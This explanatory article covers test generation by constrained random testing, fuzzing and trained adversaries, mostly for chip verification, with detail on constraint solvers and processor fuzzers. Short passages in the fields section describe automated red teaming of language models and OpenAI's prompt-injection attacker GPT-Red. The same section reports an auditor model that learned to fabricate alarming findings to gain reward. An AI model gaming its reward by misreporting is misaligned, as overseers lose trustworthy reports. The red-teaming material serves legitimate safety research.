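# Constrained random testing and learned adversaries as ways to find failures in AI systems

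## What are constrained random testing and learned adversaries?

Constrained random testing and learned adversaries are two ways of generating tests for systems too complex to check exhaustively, such as chips, programs, driving systems and language models. In constrained random testing, engineers write rules, called constraints, that every test must satisfy, and a program randomly generates tests that follow them. A learned adversary is a model that generates tests and receives a reward when the system under test fails, so it gets better at causing failures over many attempts. Constrained random testing comes from chip design, where it is the most common way of testing a design by running it. Learned adversaries are newer, and researchers now train them against processors, simulated cars and language models.

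Even a tiny system has too many possible inputs to try them all. *SoK* (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys 52 hardware fuzzers, tools that test chip designs with large numbers of generated inputs. It gives the example of four multiplexers, switches that each pass on one of two signals depending on a select pin. Each select pin can be 0 or 1 in every clock cycle, so over ten cycles there are 2^40 possible sequences, about a trillion. A real processor has far more pins and runs for billions of cycles. Similarly, the number of possible sequences of events around a car grows exponentially with the length of the drive, according to the Stanford AI Lab's overview of safety validation.

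Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification, would remove the need to choose which tests to run. Abarajithan and colleagues call it the gold standard for chips, but it does not scale to large ones. Corso, Moss and colleagues write in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that cars, aircraft and other software-controlled machines are often too complex for formal verification, and that testing them in the real world can be too dangerous during development. Engineers therefore run tests in simulation and need a way to choose them.

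Choosing tests badly is expensive. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people working on chip projects, found that verification takes roughly half of project time. Even so, only 5% of the respondents who design custom chips reported that their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster, Siemens' chief verification scientist, doubts that any single cause explains the drop.

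### Input generation, guidance and the oracle

A campaign is one complete run of a test generator against a system. Abarajithan and colleagues divide it into three parts that work within a budget. They built the framework for hardware fuzzers, but it also applies to driving and language models with almost no changes.

- Input generation determines which tests the campaign can produce.
- Guidance is the use of earlier results to decide what to try next.
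- The oracle is the check that decides whether a test exposed a failure.
- The budget is the number of tests, the time, the computing power and the human effort available.

AFL++, a popular software fuzzer, can test a program that opens PDF files. For input generation, it starts with a few PDF files, picks one, changes some of its bytes and gives the result to the program. For guidance, it records which jumps between pieces of code occur while the program runs, and roughly how often. If a file causes a jump that no earlier file caused, AFL++ keeps it as a starting point for further changes. The oracle can be a simple check for whether the program crashed or hung.

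A flaw in any of the three parts can cause a bug to be missed. If a processor test generator never issues an interrupt, it cannot expose a bug that needs one, however long it runs. A generator may also allow the right test but make it so unlikely that the testing budget runs out before the test appears.

Guidance fails when it rewards the wrong kind of progress. If coverage in the multiplexer example means the share of pins that have switched from 0 to 1 and back, one short test that switches all four pins reaches 100%. Nearly all of the trillion sequences remain untried, and the feedback can no longer guide the choice among them.

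Oracles also miss some failures. A common oracle for processors compares each program's results with those of a reference model. This oracle will pass a chip that computes every answer correctly but leaks secret data through its timing. Six of the 52 fuzzers in the survey have no pass/fail oracle and report only how much of the design they reached. Abarajithan and colleagues sum this up as "you find what you seek", meaning that a campaign finds only the failures it can generate, prioritise and recognise before the budget runs out.

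Budgets make it harder to rank methods. Detailed feedback slows down every test but may reduce the number of tests needed. The budget should include the work of writing the constraints, checks or reward, as well as computing time.

The oracle is usually a poor guide for a search because it returns "pass" both for a drive that was never in danger and for one that nearly ended in a collision. Search methods therefore also use a graded measurement. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) defines it as a fitness function F: D → R^m, which assigns m numbers to each test in the set D of possible tests. In a lane-keeping example, the number is the car's greatest distance from the centre line during the drive, and the oracle reports a failure when that distance passes a fixed threshold. The search can then favour a test that pushed the car 40 centimetres off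 centre over one that pushed it 10, even if neither counts as a failure.

### From hand-written tests to trained adversaries

Methods of generating tests differ in how much the results of earlier tests shape later ones. At one end of the range, people write each test by hand. Early red teaming of language models, in which testers deliberately tried to make a model misbehave, worked this way. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published 38,961 attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Human testers can use judgement and try unexpected attacks, but they are slow. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes existing approaches to red teaming as a bottleneck that does not scale.

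Constrained random testing generates tests automatically, but no program uses the results to guide later tests. Abarajithan and colleagues describe its use on OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, to test a block that decides which memory addresses a request may read, write or execute. The constraints keep the address ranges and permissions valid, and a constraint solver or similar program fills in the rest at random. Engineers weight the random choice of addresses, putting 98% of the weight on those in or near a selected range, where mistakes at the boundary are likely, and 2% on the extremes of the address space. After the campaign, they look at which combinations the tests missed and revise the constraints by hand.

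Fuzzing began at about the same point on the scale. The first fuzzers, in 1990, fed random input to UNIX programs and waited for crashes. Modern fuzzers such as AFL++ automatically use coverage from earlier inputs to choose new ones. Constrained random testing is also becoming more like fuzzing. A 2024 patent from the chip-software company Synopsys describes using past coverage to steer a constraint solver, and its competitors Cadence and Siemens sell tools that infer which random choices lead to which coverage. Abarajithan and colleagues place fuzzing and constrained random testing on a continuum.

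Evolutionary search keeps a population of tests, scores each one by how close it came to causing a failure, and builds the next population by combining and slightly altering the better ones. Over many rounds the population moves towards failures, without any explanation of why the system fails. *SimFusion* (2026) applies this to driving. Two parent tests might exchange their values for the car's speed and a pedestrian's distance, and the search then makes a small random change to each value to try similar tests.

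Trained adversaries are at the far end of the scale, and most of them use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The model takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted to make well-rewarded actions more likely. An adversary's actions make up the test, and its reward is high when the system under test fails or comes close to failing. A trained adversary stores what it has learned in the model itself, rather than in a collection of tests as an evolutionary search does, and can apply it to new situations. It can also react during a test. The Stanford AI Lab points out that such an adversary can choose each disturbance based on the current state of the simulated road, whereas ordinary optimisation has to search over whole sequences of disturbances at once.

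A learned adversary may or may not obey constraints. *SaFeR* (2026) trains an adversary for driving and restricts it to situations in which the car could still avoid the collision. ChatFuzz, a language model that writes test programs for processors, is rewarded partly for writing valid instructions, which encourages it to follow the rules but doesn't guarantee that it will. Constraints define which tests are allowed, and learning is a way to choose among them. A team can use either, both or neither, but if it changes both at once in an experiment, it cannot tell which one made the difference.

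### The four fields

In chip verification, a test is a program or a sequence of signals that engineers run on a simulation of the design before the chip is made. A failure is a departure from the specification, such as a wrong result, a hang or a forbidden access to data. This field has the clearest rules. They come from the chip's published architecture, which defines its legal instructions, and from the engineers who write the verification plan. Researchers have also applied learned test generation to chips. *HiFuzz* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning to assemble processor tests from blocks of instructions.

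In software fuzzing, a test is any input the program accepts, often a file or a string of bytes. Crashes, hangs and memory errors count as failures for almost any program, so a fuzzer needs little knowledge of what the program is for. This is partly why Google's OSS-Fuzz service has been able to help find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 open-source projects. The rules for inputs are loose and come from file formats and from the maintainers, who supply sample inputs. Hardware fuzzing uses the same loop, but failures are harder to detect because a faulty chip design rarely crashes its simulator.

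For automated driving, a test is a scenario that specifies the road, the weather, and the positions and movements of other road users. *Drivora* (Cheng and Briand, 2026) describes each scenario by low-level parameters and runs it in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Typical failures are collisions and leaving the lane. Regulators write some of the rules for testing. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. It requires manufacturers to show, in a structured argument called a safety case, that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs says the draft relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on such arguments and on monitoring cars in service. Manufacturers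 therefore have to work out many of the concrete rules for their tests.

For language models, a test is a prompt or a whole conversation, and a failure is an output or action that the developer does not allow. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained one model to write test questions for another and used a classifier (a model that sorts outputs into categories) to predict the reward. OpenAI later rewarded its attacking models using a combination of its own moderation models and rule-based scores. Its current attacking model, GPT-Red, targets prompt injection, in which text that a model reads while working contains hostile instructions. In *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-Red works too well to release.

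In this field, the developer usually writes the rules, builds the system and supplies the oracle. The oracle is also weaker than in the other three fields, since it is often another fallible model. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded a model for how concerning its findings about other models looked, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings.

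### Valid tests and realistic tests

A valid test satisfies the constraints, while a realistic test could plausibly occur when the system is in use. Researchers do not always distinguish the two terms. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls an input valid if it belongs to the program's input domain and the program can execute it, but *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) uses "validity" to mean that a situation is physically plausible and could actually occur.

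A valid test can still be unrealistic. For example, a simulated pedestrian may stay within every limit on speed and position but move in a way that no real pedestrian would. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) argues that failures from such tests have limited practical value. Constraints can also exclude realistic tests. A generator that always follows a chip's communication protocol wastes no time on malformed messages, but it cannot produce attacks that deliberately break the protocol. For language models, almost any text is a valid prompt, so most of the difficulty is in judging whether a prompt is realistic.

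### What a comparison has to settle

Despite the many new tools, there is little evidence about how many failures each method finds for the same budget. *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification* (2025) found no direct comparison of fuzzing with constrained random and machine-learning methods. A year and a half later, Abarajithan and colleagues still found that few hardware fuzzers had been compared with modern constrained random testing. Some studies used uniformly random inputs as their baseline, which is much easier to beat than a well-weighted set of constraints.

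A count of failures can also mislead, because a thousand failures may all come from one flaw. Failure diversity measures how many different kinds of failure a campaign found and how evenly the failures are spread across those kinds. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), reinforcement learning made an attacking model more effective, but the untrained model's successful attacks were on average slightly more diverse than those of the best trained models. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely mechanism, in which an attacker that has found high-reward prompts has little incentive to explore elsewhere.

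Both of these aims conflict with realism, because the easiest way to cause more failures, and stranger ones, is to run tests unlike anything the system will encounter in use.

The Stanford AI Lab separates three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. An adversary that makes a car crash in half of its tests shows that crashes are possible, but not how often they would happen in ordinary traffic. The same limit applies to constrained random testing. The OpenTitan engineers chose their weights to provoke errors, so the share of failing tests does not show how often the chip will fail for its users. Estimating that requires a model of how often each situation occurs in real use. Even with such a model, it is an open question, according to the Stanford AI Lab, how sure anyone can be of a system after a testing campaign finds no failures.

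## How does a constraint solver generate random tests for a chip?

A constraint solver is a program that takes a list of variables and a set of rules and finds values that satisfy every rule. In chip verification, the variables describe a test, such as which instruction to run, which address to read, or how long a packet should be. The solver makes some of its choices at random, so engineers can run it thousands of times on the same rules and get different valid tests. Getting a useful mix of tests is harder than getting valid ones, because a solver can satisfy every rule and still produce nearly the same test each time.

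### From hand-written tests to constraints

Engineers once wrote most chip tests by hand, each for one behaviour that they wanted to check. By the early 1990s, IBM was generating processor tests automatically with a tool called Genesys. Its successor, Genesys PE, became the company's main verification tool for PowerPC processors from 2000 and treated each instruction in a test as a constraint problem. The rules came from three places:

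- The processor's architecture determines what a valid program is. For example, the address of a memory access must equal the value in a base register plus an offset.
- Engineers describe the scenario they want, such as additions with at least one operand above 9,999.
- Hardware experts add hints about where bugs tend to occur. One hint makes 30% of additions come out at exactly zero.

A typical processor needed up to a few thousand architecture rules and expert hints. Genesys PE always satisfied the architecture rules and the engineers' requests, but it could drop a hint that conflicted with them. It built each program one instruction at a time, running each instruction on a reference model of the processor to work out what the registers and memory now held, then choosing the next instruction to fit. For one verification plan, IBM's engineers needed about 35,000 templates (outlines for the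 generator to fill in) with the old tool and 2,000 with Genesys PE to cover the same situations.

Other companies got this ability through programming languages made for verification. The e language was the first to include constraints, according to Teplitsky, Metodi and Azaria in *Coverage Driven Distribution of Constrained Random Stimuli*, and SystemVerilog adopted them later. Engineers usually combine SystemVerilog with UVM, the Universal Verification Methodology, which includes a standard library of reusable parts for test environments. Pal, Sinha and colleagues write in *Hardware accelerated constrained random test generation* that engineers using constrained random testing put more effort into modelling the test environment at the start, but eventually cover the chip's behaviours much faster than they could by writing each test.

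### One cycle on a real design

Abarajithan and colleagues describe the full testing cycle for OpenTitan's access-control block, which decides whether to let a memory request through. The engineers first declare the random variables. Some define the block's settings, which list address ranges and whether each allows reading, writing and execution. Others define the requests, each with an address, a command and some data.

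The engineers then add weights and constraints. The constraints keep the settings valid and preserve the structure of each request. The engineers put 98% of the weight on addresses in or near one range, because a uniformly random address in a 32-bit address space would fall inside a given 4-kilobyte range only about once in a million requests, and almost every test would check the same uninteresting refusal. They also give enabled read and write permissions twice the weight of disabled ones, so each is on about two-thirds of the time.

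The solver then produces one set of settings and a sequence of requests. It starts from a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices, so engineers can rerun a failing test exactly. Ballance points out in *Tackling Random Blind Spots with Strategy-Driven Stimulus Generation* that the same seed can produce a different test once somebody changes the design or the test environment, perhaps to fix the bug that the seed exposed.

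A simulator applies the requests to the design. A reference model calculates the correct response to each request, and a component called a scoreboard compares it with the actual response. Separate checks called assertions detect particular faults. One fails if a request does not finish in time, and another fails if a refused read returns anything other than zeros, which would mean that the block had leaked data.

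The test environment also records functional coverage, which is the share of situations on a list written by the engineers that the tests have reached. For this block the list is a cross, which contains combinations of address range, permission and decision. If it listed only single attributes, one permitted read in range A and one refused write in range B would cover both ranges, both commands and both decisions, even though no test had tried a forbidden read in range A. The engineers remove combinations they do not need, so that an empty entry shows a combination the tests still need to reach.

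After the campaign, the engineers address each coverage gap by revising the constraints, adding a test, or documenting that the situation cannot occur. Then they run the campaign again. Functional coverage doesn't measure whether the design behaved correctly; the scoreboard and assertions check that. A campaign could reach every combination on the list and still miss every bug if the reference model had the same mistakes as the design.

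### Why a solver neglects some valid tests

A small example shows how a solver can miss an important case. The following SystemVerilog code declares a one-bit variable *a* and an eight-bit variable *b*, and requires *b* to be 0 whenever *a* is 0.

```
rand bit       a;
rand bit [7:0] b;
constraint c { (a == 0) -> (b == 0); }
```

*b* can take any of 256 values when *a* is 1, but only one when *a* is 0. That makes 257 solutions, so a solver that gives each the same chance will set *a* to 0 once in 257 draws on average. Someone reading the code might expect *a* to be 0 half the time. There is a 2% chance that *a* is never 0 in 1,000 draws.

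SystemVerilog lets the engineer make the solver choose *a* before *b*. The set of solutions stays the same, but *a* is now 0 in half of the tests. This means *b* is also 0 in slightly more than half of them, which is another problem. The engineer can control how often *a* is 0 more finely by setting a weight. The table shows the effect of a weight that makes *a* = 0 in 10% of tests.

| How the solver chooses | *a* = 0 | *b* = 0 | Each other value of *b* |
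|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions equally likely | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.39% |
| *a* first, with equal chances | 50% | 50.2% | 0.20% |
| *a* first, 10% weight on 0 | 10% | 10.4% | 0.35% |

The 10% weight makes *a* = 0 about 26 times as common and costs the other values of *b* very little.

The effect gets much worse with wider variables. Rich's *SystemVerilog Constraints* gives an example with the same structure but a 32-bit data word, in which one value of the control bit forces the data to 0. There are 2^32 + 1 solutions, and only one has that control value. In practice, the solver will never pick it without a weight or an ordering instruction.

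Some cases are rare even when no constraint restricts the inputs. Suppose a test writes to one random 32-bit address and reads from another, and the design has a bug that appears only when the two are equal. The addresses match on average once in 2^32 tests, or about 4.3 billion. A simulator running 1,000 tests per second would take about 50 days on average to produce one match. If the engineer puts a 10% weight on the statement "the two addresses are equal", a match comes up about once in ten tests.

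Weights only set probabilities, so a short campaign can stray a long way from the requested mix. As Rich points out, ten flips of a fair coin give exactly five heads only 25% of the time. SystemVerilog also offers a type of variable that goes through all its values in random order before repeating any, which guarantees an exact mix over a fixed number of draws.

A more basic limitation is that somebody has to think of a rare case before giving it a weight. Ballance calls people's inability to imagine obscure combinations the "imagination gap", and closing it is one of the main reasons to test at random.

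### How solvers find and sample solutions

The simplest solver picks a random value for each variable and starts again if the values break a rule. Rich's example has two variables, X and Y, each with a value from 0 to 3, and the rule that X must be smaller than Y. Six of the 16 combinations are valid, so the solver needs 2.7 attempts on average. This method gives every solution the same chance of being chosen, but it becomes impractical when solutions are rare. If the rule requires two 32-bit values to be equal, the solver needs an average of about 4.3 billion attempts for each test.

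Binary decision diagrams avoid the wasted attempts by storing all the solutions as a graph. Each node stands for one bit, with one branch for 0 and another for 1, and the paths that end at "true" represent the solutions. The solver counts the solutions beyond every branch. It then walks through the graph from the top, taking each branch with a probability proportional to its count, which makes every solution equally likely. In the example with 257 solutions, the top node has one solution on the *a* = 0 side and 256 on the other, so the solver takes the *a* = 0 branch with probability 1/257.

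The decision diagram can become too large to build. Pal and colleagues write that these diagrams "grow alarmingly after about 100 variables", and each word of data in a 64-bit chip adds 64 variables. In *CRAVE*, Haedicke, Le and colleagues measured this on constraints for an arithmetic unit with four operations, including multiplication. An older tool that used only decision diagrams took 14 seconds to produce its first test for a 12-bit unit. It ran out of memory at 16 bits and timed out at 24 and 32 bits. The tool could address only a limited amount of memory, which may have contributed to the failure at 16 bits.

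SAT and SMT solvers search for one solution at a time instead of storing them all. A SAT solver works on formulas whose variables are true or false, and an SMT solver also handles numbers and arrays directly. Haedicke and colleagues' tool, CRAVE, starts an SMT solver and a decision diagram in parallel. It takes tests from the SMT solver until the diagram is ready, then switches to the diagram because the diagram samples solutions evenly. CRAVE produced its first test for the 32-bit arithmetic unit in 0.01 seconds.

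This speed comes with less variety. Peled, Rothenberg and Itzhaky (2022), in *SMT Sampling via Model-Guided Approximation*, note that most solvers tend to return similar solutions when a user calls them repeatedly. Their method takes one solution from an ordinary solver and widens it into a block of solutions. Suppose the rules are x − 5y ≤ 7 and x ≥ 0, and the solver returns x = 12 and y = 2. The left side of the first rule is then 2, which leaves 5 units to spare. The method divides this slack between the two variables and finds that any x from 0 to 15 works with any y of at least 2. It can then draw as many tests as needed from that block with very little computation, before calling the solver again for a new starting point. Peled and colleagues do not try to guarantee even sampling, because they consider it more important that users can adapt the sampling to their purpose.

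IBM's solver instead repeatedly removes values that cannot be part of any solution, picks a random value for one of the undecided variables, and removes the values that this choice rules out. Many practical constraints suit this method. Pal and colleagues modelled three standard bus protocols, which govern how parts of a chip exchange data, using constraints with at most two variables. Most constraints gave a range for one variable. Floating-point arithmetic is much harder. A test might require that a × b = c and also fix how many bits in each number are 1. IBM kept a separate solver based on random search for problems like this.

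### Sampling evenly from too many solutions to list

Hashing methods are designed to sample solutions evenly, as decision diagrams do, but on problems too large for decision diagrams. SAT solvers can handle problems of that size but do not sample evenly. *A Scalable and Nearly Uniform Generator of SAT Witnesses* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013) describes constraints with around 2^100 solutions, too many to list. A hashing method randomly splits such a set of solutions into small groups called cells, picks a cell at random, lists the solutions in it and picks one.

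The method creates a cell by adding parity conditions to the rules. Each condition requires the number of 1s in a random selection of the bits to be even or odd, chosen by a coin flip. About half of the solutions meet any one condition, so 95 conditions reduce 2^100 solutions to about 32, and a SAT solver can list them all. The solver may be strongly biased in which solutions it finds first, but that no longer matters because it has to find every solution in the cell.

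Chakraborty and colleagues' first algorithm, UniWit, handles formulas with several thousand variables. If there are N solutions, it returns each one with a probability of at least c/N, where c is a constant. It gives no strong upper limit on that probability, so some solutions could come up much too often. UniWit also sometimes returns no solution, and the guaranteed chance of success on each attempt is only 12.5%.

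Their next algorithm, UniGen, limits the error in both directions. In Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2014), in *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator*, the probability p of each solution satisfies

1 / ((1 + ε)(N − 1)) ≤ p ≤ (1 + ε) / (N − 1)

where the user sets the tolerance ε to any value above 1.71. The experiments used ε = 6, which means that no solution is more than about seven times as likely, or as unlikely, as it would be under perfectly even sampling. At this setting, UniGen accepts only cells with between 26 and 62 solutions. If a cell is too large or too small, it tries again with a different number of parity conditions, and gives up after four attempts. The guaranteed chance of success is 62%, but in the experiments it was at least 98%.

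UniGen is faster mainly because it uses shorter parity conditions. In a formula that describes a circuit, a few variables often determine all the others, just as a circuit's inputs determine the signals on its internal wires. UniGen applies the parity conditions only to those few variables. The largest formula in the experiments had 486,193 variables, but 31 were enough to determine the rest, so an average condition involved 16 variables instead of about 243,000. On a formula with 1,628 variables, UniGen took 2.4 seconds per solution, while UniWit took 49 minutes.

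The samples were also much closer to uniform than the guarantee requires. On a formula with 16,384 solutions, Chakraborty and colleagues drew four million samples and could hardly distinguish them from those of a perfectly uniform sampler. Speed is a bigger obstacle to using UniGen on chips. UniGen took 13 minutes to produce each solution of the largest formula, while a verification team needs many thousands of tests. The experiments also used public formulas, because companies rarely publish the constraints for their chips.

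### Is even sampling the right goal?

Chakraborty and colleagues justify sampling solutions evenly on the grounds that nobody knows in advance where the bugs are, so every solution is equally likely to expose one. The SystemVerilog standard also requires even sampling. But Teplitsky and colleagues, who work at the chip-software company Cadence, argue that even sampling is rarely effective in practice, because random testing is meant to cover as many different functional situations as possible.

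In one example, a chip writes a packet to memory, with a random 32-bit start address and an end address that cannot come before it. Packets count as small, medium or large depending on the distance between the two addresses. The engineers suspect bugs near the start and end of memory, so their 35-entry coverage list includes the first 48 and last 48 addresses, combined with all three packet sizes.

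Teplitsky and colleagues generated 1,000 packets with a solver that samples evenly. All of them were large, and none started or ended near an edge, so they reached only five of the 35 entries. The solver missed the other kinds of packet because they are rare. About one in 33,000 valid pairs of addresses makes a medium packet, one in two million makes a small one, and one in two billion starts at address 0.

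This example is a strong argument against sampling tests evenly by default. Large packets dominate because there are more ways to choose two addresses that are far apart, which has nothing to do with where designers make mistakes. Chakraborty and colleagues' argument holds only if engineers know nothing about where bugs are likely, and here they know that edges and size limits are risky. Sampling evenly still makes sense within a group of tests that engineers have no reason to tell apart, such as large packets in the middle of memory.

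### Closing the gaps in coverage

Functional coverage rises quickly at first and then slows down, because new random tests mostly repeat situations that earlier ones reached. If a list has 100 equally likely situations and each test reaches one of them, it takes 519 tests on average to reach them all, including 100 for the last one alone. Real lists take more tests because some situations are millions of times less likely than others.

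Teplitsky and colleagues describe how teams deal with the remaining gaps. Most often, teams write a test by hand for each gap, which works for a few difficult cases but takes too long for hundreds. They can also keep running random tests, but the effort grows exponentially while the gains grow only linearly. Changing the weights works better. In the packet example, equal weights on each address range and each size were enough to reach all 35 entries.

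However, weights take skill to maintain. The engineer has to copy the coverage list's goals into the constraints by hand and keep the two consistent. A weight on one variable can also shift the values of others, as the table above showed, and in the packet example even the order of the weights mattered.

Cadence let the solver read the coverage list and set the weights itself. Teplitsky and colleagues tested this method on AXI4, a widely used protocol for communication inside chips, with a coverage list of 1,651 entries. After 1,000 random transactions, the new method reached 97.5% coverage. Cadence's ordinary solver for the e language reached 79.5%, and its SystemVerilog solver, which samples evenly, reached 69%. According to curves they fitted to the results, the new method halved the remaining coverage gap about every 230 transactions, while the SystemVerilog solver needed about 870.

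These results come from the tool's maker and measure only how quickly the generated transactions covered the list. The experiment did not count bugs. The faster coverage is also unsurprising, because the solver had access to the list and the solvers it was compared with did not.

Ballance, who worked at Cadence's competitor Mentor Graphics, found an actual bug with a related method. His tool derives its goals from the constraints instead of the engineers' list. It divides each variable into ranges and tries to produce every pair of ranges from different variables. On an Ethernet controller, it met all of these goals with 180 test items. Ordinary random generation had met 85.5% of them after 2,160 items and seemed to have stalled.

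Engineers had already tested this controller with random campaigns and closed the gaps in their own coverage list. When Ballance's tool also concentrated on the smallest and largest values of each variable, it still found a case in which the controller locked up, involving very small packets, padding and checksum generation. This is one bug in one design, but it shows that tests can cover everything on a coverage list and still miss a combination that matters.

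A tool that reads the constraints and the coverage list in advance can help only with situations that a solver can connect to its random variables. For example, whether a queue inside the chip fills up depends on how the design responds to a long series of requests, and the constraints on those requests do not include the queue. A tool can instead look for the connection in the results of earlier tests. Abarajithan and colleagues name Cadence's Xcelium ML and Siemens' Questa One Sim CX as commercial examples. Such tools take over part of the revision step that the OpenTitan engineers do by hand.

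Better tools have not stopped bugs from reaching finished products. Wilson Research Group's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) found growing use of SystemVerilog, UVM and formal verification, but the share of projects whose first manufactured chip was good enough for production fell to its lowest level in two decades. Siemens' *2024 Wilson Research Group FPGA functional verification trend report* (2024) covered FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reprogram after manufacture, and found that significant bugs had escaped into production in 87% of projects. Siemens reported that by 2026 these escapes had become more common and most chip projects were behind schedule.

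These figures do not show that constrained random testing has become less effective, because designs have grown more complex over the same period and the surveys do not compare similar projects with and without the method. The headline figures also combine bugs that no test triggered with bugs that a test triggered but no check detected. Better sampling can help only with the first kind.

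## How does a fuzzer use the results of earlier tests?

In constrained random testing, engineers look at what a campaign has missed and revise the constraints by hand. A fuzzer automates this step and usually repeats it after every test. It keeps the inputs that reached something new and alters them to make later inputs. This helps only if altering a usable input usually produces another usable one, and if reaching something new makes finding a bug more likely. Processors are good for checking both conditions because researchers have run several fuzzers on the same designs.

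### The loop on a PDF reader

The PDF files that AFL++ starts with are called seeds. They form the first version of its corpus, the collection of files that it builds on. It then repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

1. It picks a parent file from the corpus. The choice depends on the file's size, how long the reader takes to process it, and how often other files have followed the same path through the code.
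2. It decides how many altered copies of the parent to make. Promising parents get more copies.
3. It makes the copies by flipping bits, adding small numbers to bytes, and inserting, deleting or overwriting chunks. Sometimes it joins parts of two files.
4. It runs the reader on each copy, using small pieces of code that it added to the reader beforehand to count the jumps. It saves any file that causes a crash or hang for the engineers.
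5. It adds a file to the corpus if the file caused a new jump or repeated a known one a noticeably different number of times.

The fuzzer groups the counts from the last step into coarse ranges. Four to seven repetitions fall in the same range, so the fuzzer sees nothing new in a file that makes a loop run five times instead of four, but it adds a file that makes the loop run eight times to the corpus.

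Keeping partial successes can save billions of tests. Suppose the file reader turns on a rarely used feature when it finds a particular four-byte code in the file. If the file reader checks one byte at a time, each correct byte leads to a new jump, so the fuzzer keeps that file and moves on to the next byte. If the fuzzer guesses randomly in the right place, it needs an average of 256 attempts per byte, or 1,024 in total. Without feedback, it would have to guess all four bytes at once, which would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average.

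The advantage disappears if the reader compares all four bytes in a single operation, because a file with three correct bytes then follows the same path as a file with none. AFL++ therefore includes a technique called Redqueen, which records the values the program compares. If one of them also appears in the file, Redqueen replaces it with the value it was compared with.

Symbolic execution handles more complicated checks. It records the conditions the program tested as formulas about the input bytes, reverses one of them, and uses a constraint solver to find an input that takes the other branch. This is slow, but Abarajithan and colleagues credit SAGE, a Microsoft Research tool, with making it work on an industrial scale by sending the solver only the relevant conditions and reusing its earlier answers.

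### When mutation breaks the input

Random changes work badly on strict formats. A traditional PDF file ends with a table that gives the byte position of every object, so inserting one byte near the start makes most of the table wrong. Much of the content is compressed, and changing one byte there often ruins everything after it in the same section. The PDF reader then rejects the file or tries to repair it, so the fuzzer keeps testing the same error-handling code. Random changes work even worse on source code, since most random edits to a C program stop it from compiling.

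*SiliFuzz* (2021) describes structure-aware fuzzing as allowing only mutations that keep the input valid. The fuzzer often uses a grammar, a set of rules for building inputs from smaller parts. It replaces one complete part with another of the same kind, such as one arithmetic expression with another, instead of changing bytes. It can also build inputs from scratch, as Csmith does for C programs. Syzkaller uses similar knowledge of input structure to generate sequences of requests to an operating system.

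An ordinary grammar has trouble with rules that connect distant parts of an input. It can require a length field followed by some data, but not that the number in the field matches the amount of data. ISLa and Fandango, two tools from the CISPA research centre in Germany, let users add such rules to a grammar as constraints. ISLa uses an SMT solver, as some chip tools do. Fandango accepts constraints written in Python and solves them with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates inputs from the grammar, then recombines and alters the ones that come closest to meeting the constraints. Neither tool needs feedback from the program under test to produce valid inputs, so both are closer to constrained random testing than to AFL++.

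Strict rules can also exclude the inputs that cause failures. In Abarajithan and colleagues' example, a generator that never sends a chip two requests at once cannot test what happens when requests compete.

The way a fuzzer turns bytes into a test also affects how well it works. In one version of NoCFuzzer, which tests the networks inside chips, each changed byte affected several message queues, and the fuzzer did worse than random testing. A likely reason is that a small change to a good test no longer produced a similar test, so keeping the good ones helped little.

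### Why processor fuzzers need a reference model

Most recent processor fuzzers target RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may design a processor for. Each test is a program, and engineers already generate such programs by constrained random testing, so fuzzing competes directly with that method.

If a faulty multiplier returns 41 instead of 42, the simulation keeps running, so the fuzzer needs a reference model, such as the RISC-V simulator Spike, to supply the right answer.

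Comparing the registers after every instruction catches errors immediately, but it slows the campaign. As Solt, Ceesay-Seitz and Razavi point out in *Cascade* (2024), it also requires somebody to find the registers in each new design, and a processor that executes instructions out of order may hold several versions of the same register. Some fuzzers compare only the final values, which is faster, but the program may overwrite a wrong value before it ends, or never reach the end.

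Reference models also have bugs. *ProcessorFuzz* (2022) reports eight new bugs in RISC-V processors and one in a reference model. A mismatch between a processor's results and the reference model's can therefore come from a bug in either one.

### Better programs without feedback

The early processor fuzzers borrowed AFL's mutation loop, and mutation broke their test programs just as it breaks PDF files. Solt and colleagues examined 500 programs from DifuzzRTL, a coverage-guided fuzzer. The median program executed only 1.7% of its randomised instructions, mostly because random values sent it down an unplanned path. Only 3% of the instructions that the median program executed were randomised, and most of the running time went to fixed code for setting up the processor and handling errors. TheHuzz, another coverage-guided fuzzer, avoided some of these problems by limiting its tests to 20 instructions.

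Solt and colleagues' fuzzer, Cascade, uses no coverage feedback. It first writes a long program whose path does not depend on the values the program calculates, and runs it once on a reference simulator to determine what each register will contain. Then it rewrites the program so that the jumps do depend on those values.

As a simplified example, suppose a series of random calculations should leave 5,000 in a register, and the next block of code starts at address 8,000. Cascade can add 3,000 to the register and jump to the resulting address. If the processor has made an error anywhere in those calculations, it jumps to the wrong address, and the program usually never finishes. Cascade can therefore detect wrong values with a time limit, without comparing registers during the run.

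Cascade's programs run to completion unless they trigger a bug, and on average 90% of the instructions they execute are randomised. Cascade took 30 minutes to match the coverage that DifuzzRTL reached in 48 hours on Rocket, a widely used open-source RISC-V processor. Coverage was measured with DifuzzRTL's own metric, which counts combinations of values in registers that control the flow of data. Solt and colleagues tested Cascade on six processors and found 37 new bugs in five of them.

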